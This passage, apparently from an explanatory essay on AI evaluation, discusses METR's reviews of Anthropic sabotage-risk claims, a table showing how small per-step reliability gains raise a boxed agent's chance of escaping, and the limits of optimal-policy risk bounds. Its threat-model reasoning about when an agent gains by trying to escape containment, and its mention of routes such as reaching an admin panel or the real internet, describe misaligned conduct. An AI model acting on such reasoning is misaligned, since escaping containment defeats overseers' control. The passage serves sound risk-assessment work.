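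Even a sound upper bound applies only to the models the testers examined. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a claim of very low risk for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic extended that claim to future models only within a stated scope. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a claim about automated research that covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

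A small improvement can overturn a judgement of this kind. Suppose the agent in the box needs to get 20 steps right in a row to escape, with no chance to correct a mistake:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

With the scores used earlier, this agent should try to escape only if its plan works more than about 56% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step from 97% to 98% changes its best choice from staying in the box to trying to escape, although its goal stays the same. A tester could easily dismiss that one-point gain as noise. Real plans often allow for corrections, which would let an agent succeed with less reliable steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Testers therefore need to renew any judgement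 based on limited abilities whenever a more capable model arrives or someone finds a better way to elicit what an existing one can do.

An optimal-policy measure would add a bound that still holds as models improve, such as a proof that nothing can reach the internet from a sealed computer. Engineers could also use the measure to find dangerous permissions before testing. On the altered shopping site, some policy could reach the administrator's panel by reading the hidden page and logging in, whether or not GPT-4o had any memory.

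An optimal-policy score would add little to METR's judgement that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk. Once a system can send messages or run programs on a connected computer, some sequence of outputs would probably do enormous damage, so the score would be high for weak and strong models alike. It wouldn't show which models could find that sequence, or how close they were to finding it. The score would also fail as an upper bound if the modeller left out a route, such as the simulated Reddit's connection to the real internet.
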